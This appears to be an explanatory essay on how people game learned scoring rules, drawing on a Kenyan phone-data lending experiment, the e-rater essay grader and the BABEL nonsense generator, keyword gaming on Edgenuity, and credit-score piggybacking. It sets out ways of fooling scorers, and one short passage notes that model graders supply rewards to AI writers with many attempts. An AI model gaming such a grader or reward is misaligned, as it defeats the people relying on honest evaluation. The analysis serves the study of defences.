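The standard rule for income would have been easier to exploit. It deducted about 0.4 shillings per text sent, while the robust rule deducted 0.1, plus another 0.1 for texts sent in the evening. The robust rule reduced the weight on outgoing calls much less, from 0.63 to 0.54, because they cost more to fake. Using the measured costs of changing behavior, the model predicts that someone of typical ability would send about 11 fewer texts a week under the standard rule.

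Participants who saw a formula for income made about 14 more calls and sent about 18 fewer texts than usual. Both changes were in the direction the formula rewarded, but the standard errors were 13 and 11, so neither is reliable alone. Across all the disclosed challenges, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the rewarded direction. People had less than a week to respond to each challenge, so any gaming began within six days of the incentive. The analysis uses weekly totals, so it cannot show how soon within that period people started.

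### The effect of disclosure on accuracy

Björkegren and colleagues judged each rule by the gap between what it paid people and what it should have paid them. They squared the gaps, averaged them and took the square root, which gives an error in dollars that counts large gaps more heavily. The table shows the average error across all traits, with standard errors in brackets.

| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
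|---|---|---|
| No incentive to game | $3.66 (0.02) | $3.73 (0.02) |
| Reward offered, formula hidden | $3.78 (0.09) | $3.71 (0.06) |
| Reward offered, formula disclosed | $4.64 (0.16) | $4.13 (0.10) |
| Model's forecast for a disclosed formula | $7.81 (0.22) | $4.03 (0.03) |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64 (standard error 5.9 percentage points). The disclosed robust rule had an error 9.3% higher than the hidden standard rule (standard error 4.2 points), so 9.3% is the increase in error for a firm that replaces a hidden standard rule with a disclosed robust one. Disclosing the robust rule raised its own error by about 11%.

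The cost of transparency fell from 86 cents to 35 cents, the reported 59% reduction. The standard error of that reduction is 18.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about a fifth to nearly the whole cost. The evidence is stronger for the simpler comparison between the two disclosed rules. The robust rule's error was 51 cents, or 11%, lower, and a gap that large would arise by chance in only about one in 50 experiments if the two rules were equally accurate.

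The choice of traits probably made disclosure look more harmful than it would be for a typical rule. The researchers favoured traits for which the standard and robust methods gave noticeably different formulas, and they acknowledge that this tends to select rules sensitive to gaming. For income alone, disclosure raised the standard rule's error by only about 4%, and the gap between the two disclosed rules could easily be due to chance.

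Phone use also predicted income poorly in this group, with ten measured behaviours together explaining less than 3% of the variation. This implies that paying everyone the same amount would have produced an error of at most about $3.62, five cents more than the standard rule's error on unmanipulated data. When its formula was disclosed, the standard rule had an error of $3.68, so it had no detectable advantage over a flat payment. A lender with a long repayment history for each customer would start with more accurate predictions, so it could lose more accuracy to manipulation.

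Another check weakens the 23% figure. Some participants had earlier earned money for one of the behaviours in the learned rule they later faced, so they had already practised faking it. When Björkegren and colleagues repeated the analysis without them, the standard rule had an error of $5.12 when hidden and $4.68 when disclosed, which would mean that disclosure helped. The hidden rule's figure has a standard error of 45 cents, so the difference could easily be noise. The robust rule still beat the standard one by 57 cents when both were disclosed. The experiment therefore supports the advantage of the robust rule better than it supports any particular estimate of how much disclosure increases error.

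Technical problems also affected the trial. A power outage and an app fault prevented many people from uploading data in the first two weeks of learned rules, and the team dropped a later week after a server failure. After the experiment ended, the team also found errors in its cost estimates. These errors had little effect on the rules, since the typical robust rule used in the field was predicted to achieve 90% of the improvement of the corrected version.

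The table's least accurate forecast is for the disclosed standard rule. The model predicted that the rule's error would more than double, to $7.81, but it reached only $4.64. Participants either left a great deal of money unclaimed or could not fake as much as the model predicted. The forecast for the robust rule was close, at $4.03 against an actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by steering the designer away from rules that people can easily game, and that precise cost estimates may not be essential.

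If so, a designer might do nearly as well by dropping the behaviours that are easiest to fake. In simulations for income, a disclosed standard rule had an error of $3.88. Restricting it to the half of behaviours that were hardest to fake cut the error to $3.60, compared with $3.59 for the robust rule. But the designer still has to know which behaviours belong in that half, and in other cases the restriction discards useful information. For intelligence, the restricted rule did slightly worse than the full standard rule.

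Retraining looked less dependable. When the team simulated it using the Kenyan cost estimates, the standard method performed nearly as well as the robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the retrained rule eventually became less accurate than the original.

### Hidden rules and a patient fraudster

When the formula was hidden, the rules lost little accuracy once money was at stake. The standard rule's error was 12 cents, or about 3%, higher than on honest data. The robust rule was slightly less accurate than the standard rule on honest data. With money at stake and the formula hidden, its error was 2% lower than the standard rule's, but that difference could be due to chance.

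People who did not know the formula often guessed wrong, and only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction that paid. In the income challenge, they made slightly fewer calls and sent more texts than usual, both of which the standard rule penalised. These average changes were too small to distinguish from normal variation.

This was an easy test for secrecy, however, because participants usually faced a different challenge each week and were told only what they had earned when it ended. The team never gave anyone a hidden challenge for a trait after showing them a formula for that trait. The experiment had seven usable weeks of learned rules, and participants had little reason to spend them reverse-engineering a formula that paid at most $10. The average payout under the disclosed rules was about $4, close to the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the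 time. But participants could keep the money, while a borrower who fakes a good score still has to repay the loan or default.

Björkegren and colleagues quote a September 2015 Bloomberg report about a man who studied a commercial digital lender's approvals for several months. He used 30 SIM cards to generate different patterns of phone use and worked out what the algorithm rewarded, then took $30,000 in a single day and disappeared. That is 3,000 times the most that anyone in the experiment could earn in a week.

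With SIM cards for 30 phone numbers, the man could solve the problem that defeated participants in the hidden challenges. He could vary one behaviour at a time and compare the lender's decisions, much as the researchers did when they assigned payments at random. He also had months to do this, and he learned something from every approval or refusal. A lender watching for losses would have noticed little in that time, because the large theft came only after he had learned the rule.

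This is a single press account, and we can't tell from it how many people tried the same thing and failed. It does show that one determined person can defeat a hidden rule without an insider's help. For a lender that relies on secrecy, limiting how many accounts one person can open may matter as much as hiding the formula.

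## Stress tests: nonsense essays and automated graders

Unlike the man with 30 SIM cards, who had to infer a lender's rule from its approvals, anyone who wanted to fool the best-known essay grader could start from a published description of it. Educational Testing Service (ETS) runs the GRE, a test for graduate-school applicants, and TOEFL, a test of English. It has used the grading program e-rater since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes how a later version works.

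Essay grades rarely decide a payment directly. GRE and TOEFL scores help universities decide whom to admit, and a grade on a course platform counts towards course credit. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by the US National Council of Teachers of English, says that writing test results can affect teachers' livelihoods and the fate of schools.

### What e-rater measures

E-rater is a simple learned scorer. It reduces an essay to about a dozen numbers, called features, and combines them with a linear regression to predict the grade a human would give, usually from 1 to 6. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) lists the features. Some count errors in grammar, usage and mechanics, such as spelling mistakes. Others measure vocabulary, sentence variety, organization and "development".

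According to *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020), the program derives those last two, which sound like judgements about an argument, from the number of discourse elements in the essay (roughly its paragraphs) and their average length. It rates vocabulary by how rare and how long the words are. Les Perelman, a retired director of writing programmes at MIT and a persistent critic of automated grading, compares this to judging how well read people are by their bookshelves, even though decorators can buy books by the foot. Hardt and colleagues give a similar example of parents with an attic of unread books.

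These stand-ins do well on honest essays. *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring* (Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani, 2010) compared grades on GRE "issue" essays, in which the writer argues for a position. E-rater's scores had a correlation of 0.79 with one human rater's, compared with 0.74 for a second human's. Adding features that compared an essay's vocabulary with that of other essays on the same topic raised e-rater's figure only to 0.80. Attali and colleagues concluded that the human raters were not giving content much weight either, which makes the human grade a rather doubtful ground truth.

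Length is also a better clue to quality than it might seem. ETS once had e-rater reject essays of more than 800 words. Among the rejected essays of 800 to 1,000 words, its researchers found that human raters had given the top mark to 35% of the issue essays and 74% of the "argument" essays, in which the writer criticises someone else's reasoning. ETS raised the limit to 1,000 words.

### Experts try to trick the program

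ETS ran the first of these stress tests itself. In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited professors, students and testing specialists to write GRE essays that e-rater would grade too high or too low. The writers received a description of the program, including cue words it looked for. Twenty-seven people wrote 63 essays, and two trained readers graded each one without knowing what its writer intended.

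The writers expected e-rater to overrate 30 of the essays, and it overrated 26, 20 of them by at least one point on the six-point scale and three by three points or more. The crudest trick, repeating the same paragraphs several times, produced some of the largest overestimates. Getting a grade that was too low was harder, and only 10 of 24 attempts worked. This may mean that e-rater scored the whole batch too high, in which case the writers' skill does not explain all 26 successes.

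The two human readers' scores on these essays still correlated at 0.82, but e-rater's scores correlated with theirs at only 0.42 and 0.37. The 0.79 correlation on ordinary essays comes from a later version of the program, so improvements may explain part of the difference. Even so, a scorer can match human graders on honest work and lose much of that agreement when writers try to exploit it. Most studies that defend automated grading report only the agreement on ordinary essays, which leaves open how much of it would remain when writers try to trick the scorer.

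ETS acknowledged that e-rater might fail as the only grader in a high-stakes test. Later versions flag repetitive essays and send them directly to human raters. According to FairTest's *Testing Computerized Writing Exams (expanded)*, a pupil in Virginia found a similar weakness in a school grading system built by ETS. The pupil's essay began by repeating one sentence about wanting to see whether the program worked, and it received the highest score.

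### BABEL

Experts might be able to fool an automated grader when students can't, so in 2014 Perelman set out to test whether a program with less intelligence than any student could do it. He and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, built BABEL, the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator. It takes one to three keywords and generates an essay that is mostly grammatical, full of rare words and meaningless. One essay on holidays contains the claim that "snowfall is pugnaciously Libertarian".

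The team built BABEL in four weeks, meeting once a week. They based the design largely on Attali and Burstein's description of e-rater, but BABEL's essays also earned high scores from the three other grading engines they could access. Perelman writes in *BABEL Generator* that they succeeded on the first try. Pearson, another testing company, refused them access to its grader. Perelman got access to e-rater by paying for ETS's GRE practice website, where the program graded essays without a human reader.

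The website graded 38 BABEL essays. None scored below 4 out of 6, and the average was 5.3. Perelman's published results show a clear pattern when sorted by length.

| Length of essay | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481–673 words | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 788–946 words | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 955–998 words | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

Perelman made the longer essays by shuffling together the paragraphs of two shorter ones. This added paragraphs as well as words, so the table does not show the effect of word count separately from that of paragraph count. Another essay of 1,071 words received no score because it exceeded the length limit.

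A student would find the top row of this table easier to imitate than the bottom one. GRE candidates have 30 minutes for each essay, so writing 950 words would require typing about 32 words a minute without stopping to think. BABEL can add length and rare words with no effort. The experiment shows which features raise an e-rater score, but it doesn't measure how hard those features are to fake. Björkegren and colleagues measured the difficulty of faking phone use.

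Cahill and colleagues, two of whom worked at ETS, repeated the test on a much larger scale. They generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays for 100 topics from five writing tasks in the company's high-stakes exams. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none as suspicious. A 2016 version, which had new features for coherence and grammaticality, marked many essays down to 3 in three of the tasks. Scores barely changed on a test for future teachers, and did not change at all on a task that asks learners of English to summarise two sources.

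The researchers then compared the BABEL essays, feature by feature, with student essays that had earned similar scores. The two groups did not overlap in vocabulary, with BABEL using more unusual words than practically any student. A person might take that as a warning, but a linear regression doesn't check whether any human writer would produce such a value.

### A detector, and an argument about what it detects

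Those strange values made BABEL essays easy to detect. Cahill and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to tell them from student essays using e-rater's own features. It correctly classified all 41,260 essays held back for testing, a little over half of which came from BABEL.

They also ran the detector on 434,656 real exam essays to see how many it would flag. It flagged 90 across five tasks, or about one essay in 4,800. The paper's summary gives the total as 76, but that is the count for only one task. Human graders had already given 89 of the 90 the lowest mark or judged them impossible to score, and the other had received a 2. A flag in a high-stakes exam would only send the essay to another human reader, so the detector poses little danger to honest students.

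The detector was tested only on essays like those it was trained on, which limits what its 100% accuracy shows. Cahill and colleagues split their essays at random, so the test essays came from the same generator and set of topics as the training essays. They point out that an essay mixing some nonsense into reasonable text could be harder to identify.

Perelman called the detector "a solution in search of a problem". BABEL is a research tool that students cannot run in an exam room, and Cahill and colleagues had conceded that no student was likely to produce such text. Students can, however, pad their essays and memorise impressive words, and Perelman thought the detector would almost certainly miss this.

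Perelman is right about what the detector does, but BABEL can't fully support the claim about students. In the closest direct test, a 2014 ETS study by Bejar and colleagues replaced up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same score. Perelman fairly objects that 5% is very little, only ten words in a 200-word essay. A well-coached student would do something between changing a few words, as the ETS study did, and replacing the whole essay, as BABEL did.

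A more general defence would measure whether an essay makes sense. Cahill and colleagues tried a rough version that calculates how closely related an essay's words are. On the opinion task from the English test, student essays averaged 0.132 and BABEL essays 0.093, with almost no overlap. On the summary task, student essays averaged 0.103, and the two groups overlapped considerably. So the measure worked worst on the one task where the newer e-rater had not lowered BABEL's scores.

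ETS was building the detector into e-rater in 2018, and it patented the method in December 2023. The detector worked against the program it was trained on. That doesn't show that it reduced gaming by students, and there may have been no BABEL-style gaming to reduce.

### Students with something to gain

The clearest case of students gaming an automated grader involves Edgenuity, an online course platform whose scorer was much cruder than e-rater. On some short-answer questions, it gave 100% to any answer containing at least one expected keyword and zero to all others. This was a hand-written rule that involved no machine learning, though newspapers called it artificial intelligence.

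In autumn 2020 Lazare Simmons, a 12-year-old in Los Angeles, got 50% on a first history assignment. According to Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades*, the mark arrived less than a second after Lazare submitted the answers, so Lazare's mother, the historian Dana Simmons, realized that software had done the marking. By trial and error, they found that a couple of sentences followed by a list of relevant terms earned full marks.

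As early as April 2020, a user on a consumer website answered greta s.'s (2019) question, *How does it automatically grade the short answer questions?*, by saying that the program looked for keywords. The reply is anonymous and is weak evidence of anything except when the claim was made. In The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm*, one student described using keywords when "completely clueless", and another did not use them in every answer so as not to get caught.

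More than 20,000 American schools were using Edgenuity's platform at the time, according to Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*, although short answers made up only a small part of the work. Curmudgucation (2020) reports that Edgenuity defended the algorithm by saying it should not "supplant" grading by teachers. Teachers could review and change the marks, but students said they saw little sign of this, and a review that exists only as an option in the software will not deter anyone from gaming the algorithm.

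The evidence of real gaming is less direct for learned graders. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues studied more than 750,000 GRE essays in *Evaluation of the e-rater® Scoring Engine for the GRE® Issue and Argument Prompts* (2012) and found that e-rater scored issue essays from test takers in China up to 0.60 standard deviations higher than human raters did. Another ETS team, which Perelman quotes, suggested that the cause might be coaching schools, which have students memorise long passages. E-rater would score these passages as fluent and well organised, while a human reader might notice that they hardly addressed the question. Human raters did report prefabricated text in many of these essays, according to ETS research quoted by TOEFL Resources, a tutor's blog.

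Coaching is probably part of the explanation. But Perelman also notes that e-rater misses about half of the mistakes with "a" and "the", which are a common difficulty for Mandarin speakers. This would raise their scores without any gaming. The same study found an error in the other direction for African American test takers: e-rater graded their argument essays up to 0.18 standard deviations lower than human graders did. A gap between machine and human scores is a reason to look for gaming, but at least some of the gap here has other causes.

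Memorised prose also predates e-rater. Perelman cites a 1983 report from Brooklyn College, where readers marking placement essays found a batch that used the same connecting words in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. The students had been coached to please human graders. The readers noticed because they saw the essays together, an advantage that a program scoring each essay separately lacks.

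### What a second reader adds

When ETS introduced e-rater to the GRE in 2008, it kept human readers. Ramineni and colleagues describe a cautious process in which the program only checks the human grade. A person grades the essay first, and that grade stands if e-rater's score is within half a point of it. If the gap is larger, a second person grades the essay and ETS averages the two human grades.

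Suppose a BABEL essay gets a 5 from e-rater and a 1 from the first human reader. The gap brings in a second reader, who presumably also gives it a 1, and the final grade is 1. Under this rule the machine's score never enters the grade, so inflating it only gets the writer another human reading. The rule requires a lot of human work, since ETS expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need a second reader.

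By 2020 the company's website, which Perelman quotes, described a different rule, under which the final grade was the average of the human and e-rater scores if the two closely agreed. Perelman complains that e-rater therefore supplied half the grade. That is true whenever the two agree, but it overstates what a student could gain. If "closely" still meant within half a point, an inflated e-rater score could raise an essay's grade by at most a quarter of a point, because a larger disagreement would remove the e-rater score from the grade. Comparing two scorers with different weaknesses limits how much a student can gain by fooling one of them.

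The limit depends on a person reading every essay, and automatic flags are a weaker substitute. In Ramineni and colleagues' data, flags for problems such as excessive repetition or unsuitable length caught 96% of the issue essays and 93% of the argument essays that human readers had scored 0, while sending only about 1% of all issue essays and 3% of all argument essays for a second human score. The flags worked well on blank, copied or irrelevant answers, but those in the 2014 engine caught none of the BABEL essays because nobody had yet designed a flag for fluent nonsense.

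A few authorities have decided against automated grading. Australia planned to use it for the writing part of its national school tests by 2020, but postponed the plan indefinitely after criticism from Perelman and others.

### TOEFL and the GRE in 2026

The GRE essay still gets both human review and an e-rater score, according to College Ave's *How is the GRE Scored?* (2026). TOEFL now relies more on automated scoring. Since January 2026, ETS's AI scoring engine has graded test takers' emails, discussion posts and spoken answers, according to the company's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT® Enhancements* (2026). Human ratings train the engine and provide oversight.

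The engine belongs to the same family as e-rater. The *TOEFL iBT® Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learns to predict human grades from features of the writing. For an email, these include the number of sentences, how common the words are, and hedging words as a sign of politeness. These features are still stand-ins for writing quality, and a student could learn to supply more of them.

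Manna and colleagues report that the engine's writing scores have a correlation of 0.86 with human grades, against 0.85 between two humans. This comparison favors the engine because its figure uses the average of two human grades, which is less noisy than a single grade. If human raters are equally reliable, a third rater should have a correlation of about 0.88 with that average. The engine is therefore slightly worse than an extra human rater on writing. For speaking, the same calculation gives about 0.97 for a human, compared with 0.89 for the engine. Both results come from random samples of responses, so they mostly describe people who were not trying to fool the engine.

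ETS has also reduced the amount of human reading. TOEFL Resources reports that a person and a machine used to score every response, and quotes a newer ETS document as saying that AI "manages most of the scoring" while people review a sample. ETS representatives told Sabancı University that some responses might not get human review. According to the manual, people grade the responses that get low-confidence scores from the engine and regularly review a random sample of the rest.

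Sending uncertain cases to people helps with answers the engine can't score confidently. It does much less about answers that get a high score without being flagged, as BABEL's essays did in 2014, and a successful gamer would produce answers of that kind. The random sample can catch them, but only at the rate ETS draws it. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's terms, deterrence depends on that rate multiplied by what a test taker loses when caught. The manual presents the sample as a way to monitor quality and update the model, which could improve the engine over time without putting any particular test taker at much risk of being caught.

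A general language model told to grade an essay can follow the meaning of a passage, so it would probably reject BABEL's prose at once. We can learn little from the results above about what might fool it. Such graders already supply rewards in AI training, where the writer is another model that gets far more attempts than any student.

Language models have made one kind of cheating much easier. BABEL could produce only gibberish, but a current model can write a relevant, coherent essay. *AI-generated Essays* (2024) had several models answer GRE questions and compared the grades from trained readers with those from e-rater. Submitting such an essay as one's own is input tampering, since the essay may deserve its grade but the person submitting it did not write it, and better grading cannot fix that. ETS regards this mainly as a problem for unsupervised writing. For TOEFL tests taken at home,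 it protects the input with a human proctor, a second camera and software that stops test takers from switching to another application.

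## Lending records: how borrowers and lenders changed under credit scores

The best check ETS has on an essay's score is another person's grade. Lenders have a better one, because they eventually find out whether a borrower repaid. Even so, credit scores changed how American borrowers and lenders behaved. Some borrowers paid to have a stranger's repayment record added to their own, and some lenders stopped looking into anything the score left out.

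### From past defaults to the price of a loan

The firms that sell credit scores don't publish their formulas, so staff at the US Federal Reserve Board built a substitute by imitating the industry's methods (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010, *Credit Where None is Due?*). They took about 300,000 files dated June 2003 from TransUnion, a credit bureau that collects repayment records from lenders, and checked what each person did over the next 18 months. They classed anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on an account as a bad borrower and anyone who kept up with their payments as a good one.

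The staff then used three linear regressions to predict that outcome from facts in the 2003 file, such as the age of the oldest account or the number of serious late payments. The fitting procedure chose from 312 such facts, adding them until another barely improved the prediction. One regression was for people with no more than two accounts, one for people with longer files and a serious blemish such as a bankruptcy, and one for everybody else. The staff converted the results to a scale from 0 to 100, on which a quarter of people score 25 or less. One point on this scale equals roughly five on that of FICO, the main American credit score, which runs from 300 to 850.

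Credit scores come from a simple learned model. *Credit Scores* (2024) reports that score companies attribute 35% of the variation in their scores to payment history, 30% to amounts owed, and 15% to the length of the credit history. New borrowing and the mix of credit types account for 10% each.

*Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) explains that a borrower's credit score often strongly affects the interest rate, down payment and credit limit. Researchers quoted by Money (2026) roughly estimated that 30 extra points save a borrower about $13,265 in interest on a 30-year mortgage of $350,000, and about $340 on a five-year car loan of $25,000.

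### Renting a stranger's credit history

An authorised user is someone who can use another person's credit card but is not liable for the debt. Card issuers generally report the account to the credit bureaus under both names, and the authorised user's file then shows the account's whole history. If the cardholder has paid on time for 20 years, the file of someone added today will show those 20 years of on-time payments.

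In 2007, companies began charging people to be added as authorized users on strangers' credit card accounts, which could raise their credit scores. The practice is known as piggybacking. Avery and colleagues cite industry sources who put the price at $1,000 to $2,000, while a cardholder who rented out an account could earn about $200 a month. The customer received neither a card nor the account number, so could not spend from the account.

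Piggybacking doesn't quite fit the category of input tampering, because every entry in the file is true. The account exists, somebody paid it on time, and the customer is an authorised user. The scorer wrongly treats someone else's payments as evidence about the customer.

To estimate how much a rented account could raise a score, Avery and colleagues took the files of 232,467 people and added one excellent account to each. The account was 16 years old, with a $15,000 limit, $1 owed and no missed payments. The average gain was 6.9 points, or about 35 on the FICO scale, but the gain depended a lot on where a person started. The table gives some of the published averages.

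| Starting score (0–100) | Average gain | Rough equivalent in FICO points |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10.2 | 51 |
| 24 | 4.5 | 23 |
| 43 | 12.7 | 64 |
| 59 | 10.6 | 53 |
| 76 | 4.9 | 24 |
| 90 | 1.5 | 7 |
| 100 | −1.5 | −8 |

A good account can lower a score because it may move a person with few accounts to a different one of the three regressions.

The contents of the file mattered more than the starting score. People whose oldest account was less than two years old gained 22.4 points on average, or about 112 on the FICO scale, while those with more than ten accounts gained 3.5. Half of the subprime borrowers (the riskiest category) with no more than two accounts moved into a better category, compared with 8% of those with two or more late payments in the past two years.

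This means people with bad records, the obvious customers for a credit-repair company, had much less to gain than people with hardly any record. A US court case supports this. The Federal Trade Commission sued RCA Credit Services, which had promised that piggybacking would lift its customers' FICO scores into the 700s. Duque-Ribeiro's *FICO assists FTC in case against credit repair organization* reports that in FICO's simulations this rarely worked for people with low scores. The court ruled against the company. American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update* mentions gains of up to 400 points under older versions of FICO. Gains that large, which would equal 80 points on the Federal Reserve's scale, must have been very unusual if they happened at all.

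Whether renting an account was worth the price also depended on the loan. Based on savings figures from Money, which are for loans made much later, an average gain of 35 points would easily save a borrower more than $2,000 on a large mortgage. For a car loan, renting an account would not be worth even $1,000 unless the borrower would otherwise have been refused.

Avery and colleagues regard their simulated account as a reasonable upper bound. But they cite a TransUnion paper that found the accounts on offer often had limits above $50,000, and a customer could rent two. A larger limitation is that the simulation estimates what people could gain from piggybacking but not how many tried it. Nobody could count the customers, because bureau files do not show whether a person added to an account is a paying stranger, a daughter or a business partner.

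### Why scorers could not simply drop the accounts

An equal-credit law prevented the obvious remedy, which was to ignore authorised-user accounts. In the 1970s women complained that they could not get credit because lenders had reported accounts shared with their husbands under the husband's name alone. The Federal Reserve's Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, therefore requires lenders to report authorised users who are spouses. When assessing an applicant, lenders must also consider any available history from a spouse's account on which the applicant is an authorised user.

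Lenders report all authorised users without saying which are spouses, so anyone working from a bureau file has to count every authorised-user account to be sure of including the spouses' accounts.

The duty falls on lenders, so a company may sell a score that leaves these accounts out. VantageScore, a rival to FICO, left them out, and Equifax, another bureau, advertised this once piggybacking became a worry, insideARM reported. But many lenders had been relying on FICO to meet their obligations under the act, according to an executive at Fair Isaac (now FICO) quoted by Electronic Payments International. A lender that used a score without these accounts would presumably have had to examine spouses' accounts some other way.

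Dropping the accounts would have made the score only slightly less accurate. Avery and colleagues refitted their model without them and compared the two versions using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap, at any cut-off score, between the percentage of bad borrowers who fall below it and the percentage of good borrowers who do. Without the accounts, the statistic fell from 57.1 to 57.0. It fell more for people with no more than two accounts of their own, from 42.7 to 40.2, but rose from 51.6 to 53.6 for people with three to five accounts.

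These figures come from files dated four years before companies started selling access, so most of the authorised users in them were probably real relatives. They show how useful the feature was when people had little reason to fake it. They also suggest that it helped most with people who had very short files, the same people who had the most to gain from renting access.

The original reason for the rule had also weakened by 2003, when married women averaged 16.69 accounts of their own and married men averaged 16.72.

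### From the first announcement to FICO 8

Fair Isaac had counted authorised-user accounts since the late 1980s, so people had an incentive to be added to others' accounts for nearly two decades before companies began selling access. Parents could have been adding children to raise their scores throughout that time without leaving any record of why. Strangers needed somebody to match them up, and American Banker attributes this trade to credit-repair websites.

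Within months, the company announced that the next version of the score, FICO 08, would ignore authorised users and should reach lenders that September (press release of 5 June 2007, quoted in The Credit Scoring Site's *A bleak account*). Major lenders had asked for the change, according to American Banker. In the same article, a former Fair Isaac manager blamed card issuers, who could have asked each new authorised user how they knew the cardholder. This would have dealt with the problem at its source, but the issuer would have had to do the asking while other lenders got much of the benefit.

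American Banker's *Fair Isaac To Keep Authorized Card Account Users in FICO 08* reports that some lenders then pointed out that they needed the authorised-user accounts to comply with the equal-credit act. On 31 July 2008 Fair Isaac (2008) announced that it would restore the accounts to FICO 08, using a patent-pending method to limit the effect of tampering. It estimated that more than 50 million Americans were legitimate authorised users.

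The new version, later renamed FICO 8, came out in early 2009, according to FICO (2009). Of the three large credit bureaus, TransUnion and Equifax offered it that year and Experian in 2011, according to the consumer site Moneyzine. FICO (2010) reported that more than 2,500 banks and other institutions had adopted it by July 2010. But Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that backed nearly all new mortgages at the time, kept using older versions, as *New Credit Score Could Help Millions, Eventually* explains. So the old formula stayed in use longest in the market where extra points were worth the most. A company that sells scores has to wait for its customers to switch, whereas Amazon can correct its click filter overnight because it runs the filter itself.

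Avery and colleagues describe the change as putting less weight on authorised-user accounts. This resembles what Frankel and Kartik recommend for data that people can manipulate, though Fair Isaac also claimed that its method targeted abuse. TransUnion promised that the change "materially reduces" the effect of piggybacking. Neither company said how much a rented account still adds to a score under FICO 8, so the evidence that this defence worked comes mainly from firms selling the score.

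### Borrowed histories within the family

FICO 8 was meant to keep counting real family members who are added to a relative's credit card, and many parents have noticed. Fortune (2023) describes TikTok videos that urge parents to add their children to a card. One video promises a score of 800 by age 18.

Researchers at Rice University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison analysed 16 years of credit data, and Money reported their findings in February 2026. Young adults who had been authorised users on relatives' credit cards had scores about 30 points higher than others their age. The boost ranged from 22 to 42 points, depending on how long they had been on the card. They were also 2.7 percentage points more likely to get a car loan and 2.9 percentage points more likely to get a mortgage. About 16% of 21-year-olds are now authorised users, nearly double the share in 2010.

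The researchers then compared these borrowers with people who had earned the same initial scores on their own. The authorised users were 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt. For those with long borrowed histories, the difference was 1.7 to 1.9 percentage points. The researchers concluded that borrowed histories "systematically inflate credit scores relative to true credit quality".

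The new finding is that a person who has a score of 700 with a parent's help is a slightly worse risk than a person who has the same score without it. This does not mean that authorised users are worse borrowers than average. In the Federal Reserve's data they had higher VantageScores than other people, and VantageScore ignores the accounts on which they are authorised users. Many of these parents may only have wanted to give their child a card, but lenders face the same error whatever the motive, because the score counts the parent's habits as the child's.

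After a few years the young borrowers' scores fell to a level that reflected their own behaviour. By then they already had the loans.

There is also a case for sympathy with young borrowers who use a parent's card to improve their scores. *Credit Scores* suggests that the weight given to new credit and the length of a person's credit history may be one reason scores tend to misjudge young and low-income borrowers. A reliable 20-year-old cannot make an account older, and using a parent's card is one of the few ways around the problem, though only for people whose parents have good credit.

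### Lenders who sold their loans

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders sold more and more of their subprime mortgages to investors through securitisation, in which a firm buys loans, pools them and sells securities backed by the repayments. Investors judged the loans largely by the borrower's FICO score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, so these two numbers helped determine the price a lender received for the loans it sold.

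A loan officer can find out much more than that, for example that the applicant's employer is about to close or that the appraiser has overvalued the house. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, call this soft information, meaning anything a third party cannot verify. It costs money to collect, and the lender cannot credibly pass it on to an investor.

A made-up example shows what their argument implies. Suppose 100 applicants have the same score, and ten of them will default, each costing whoever holds the loan $50,000. A loan officer could identify those ten by checking all 100 applicants at $300 each. A lender that keeps its loans would spend $30,000 to avoid losing $500,000. Suppose instead that the lender sells a random share α of its loans. Buyers see only the score, so they pay the lender what it lent on each loan. Checking then saves the lender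 only (1 − α) × $500,000, which is less than the $30,000 cost once it sells more than 94% of its loans.

Borrowers with a given score become worse on average when the lender stops turning away bad risks whose scores look fine, even if nobody falsifies a score. In the 2015 version of their paper, Seru, Rajan and Vig go further and say that lenders had an incentive to make loans that rated well on the reported characteristics even when unreported ones pointed to a worse borrower.

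Among securitised subprime mortgages issued in 1997, the FICO score and the loan-to-value ratio together explained only 3% of the variation in interest rates, so lenders must have been setting rates mostly on other grounds. Among those issued in 2006, the two numbers explained almost 50%. Over the same period, the rates paid by borrowers with the same score grew more similar, especially for those with low scores, where information that is hard to put into numbers matters most.

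Rajan and colleagues then fitted a model of default to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold relatively few, and used it to predict defaults on loans issued from 2001 onwards. The model predicted too few defaults, and the shortfall grew as securitisation increased. The shortfall was largest for borrowers with low scores and large loans relative to the value of the house. As a check, they fitted the model to some of the early low-documentation loans and predicted the outcomes of loans from 1999 and 2000. The average error was about zero, so the method did not produce the shortfall.

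Falling house prices are the obvious alternative explanation for the model's error, and probably account for a good part of it. Rajan and colleagues refitted their model on a moving window of recent loans and included the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after a loan. About half of the error remained. The model also predicted too few defaults on loans issued between 2001 and 2004, while prices were still rising. However, all the loans in the data were securitised, so the evidence comes from comparing years, and other aspects of subprime lending may have changed over the same decade.

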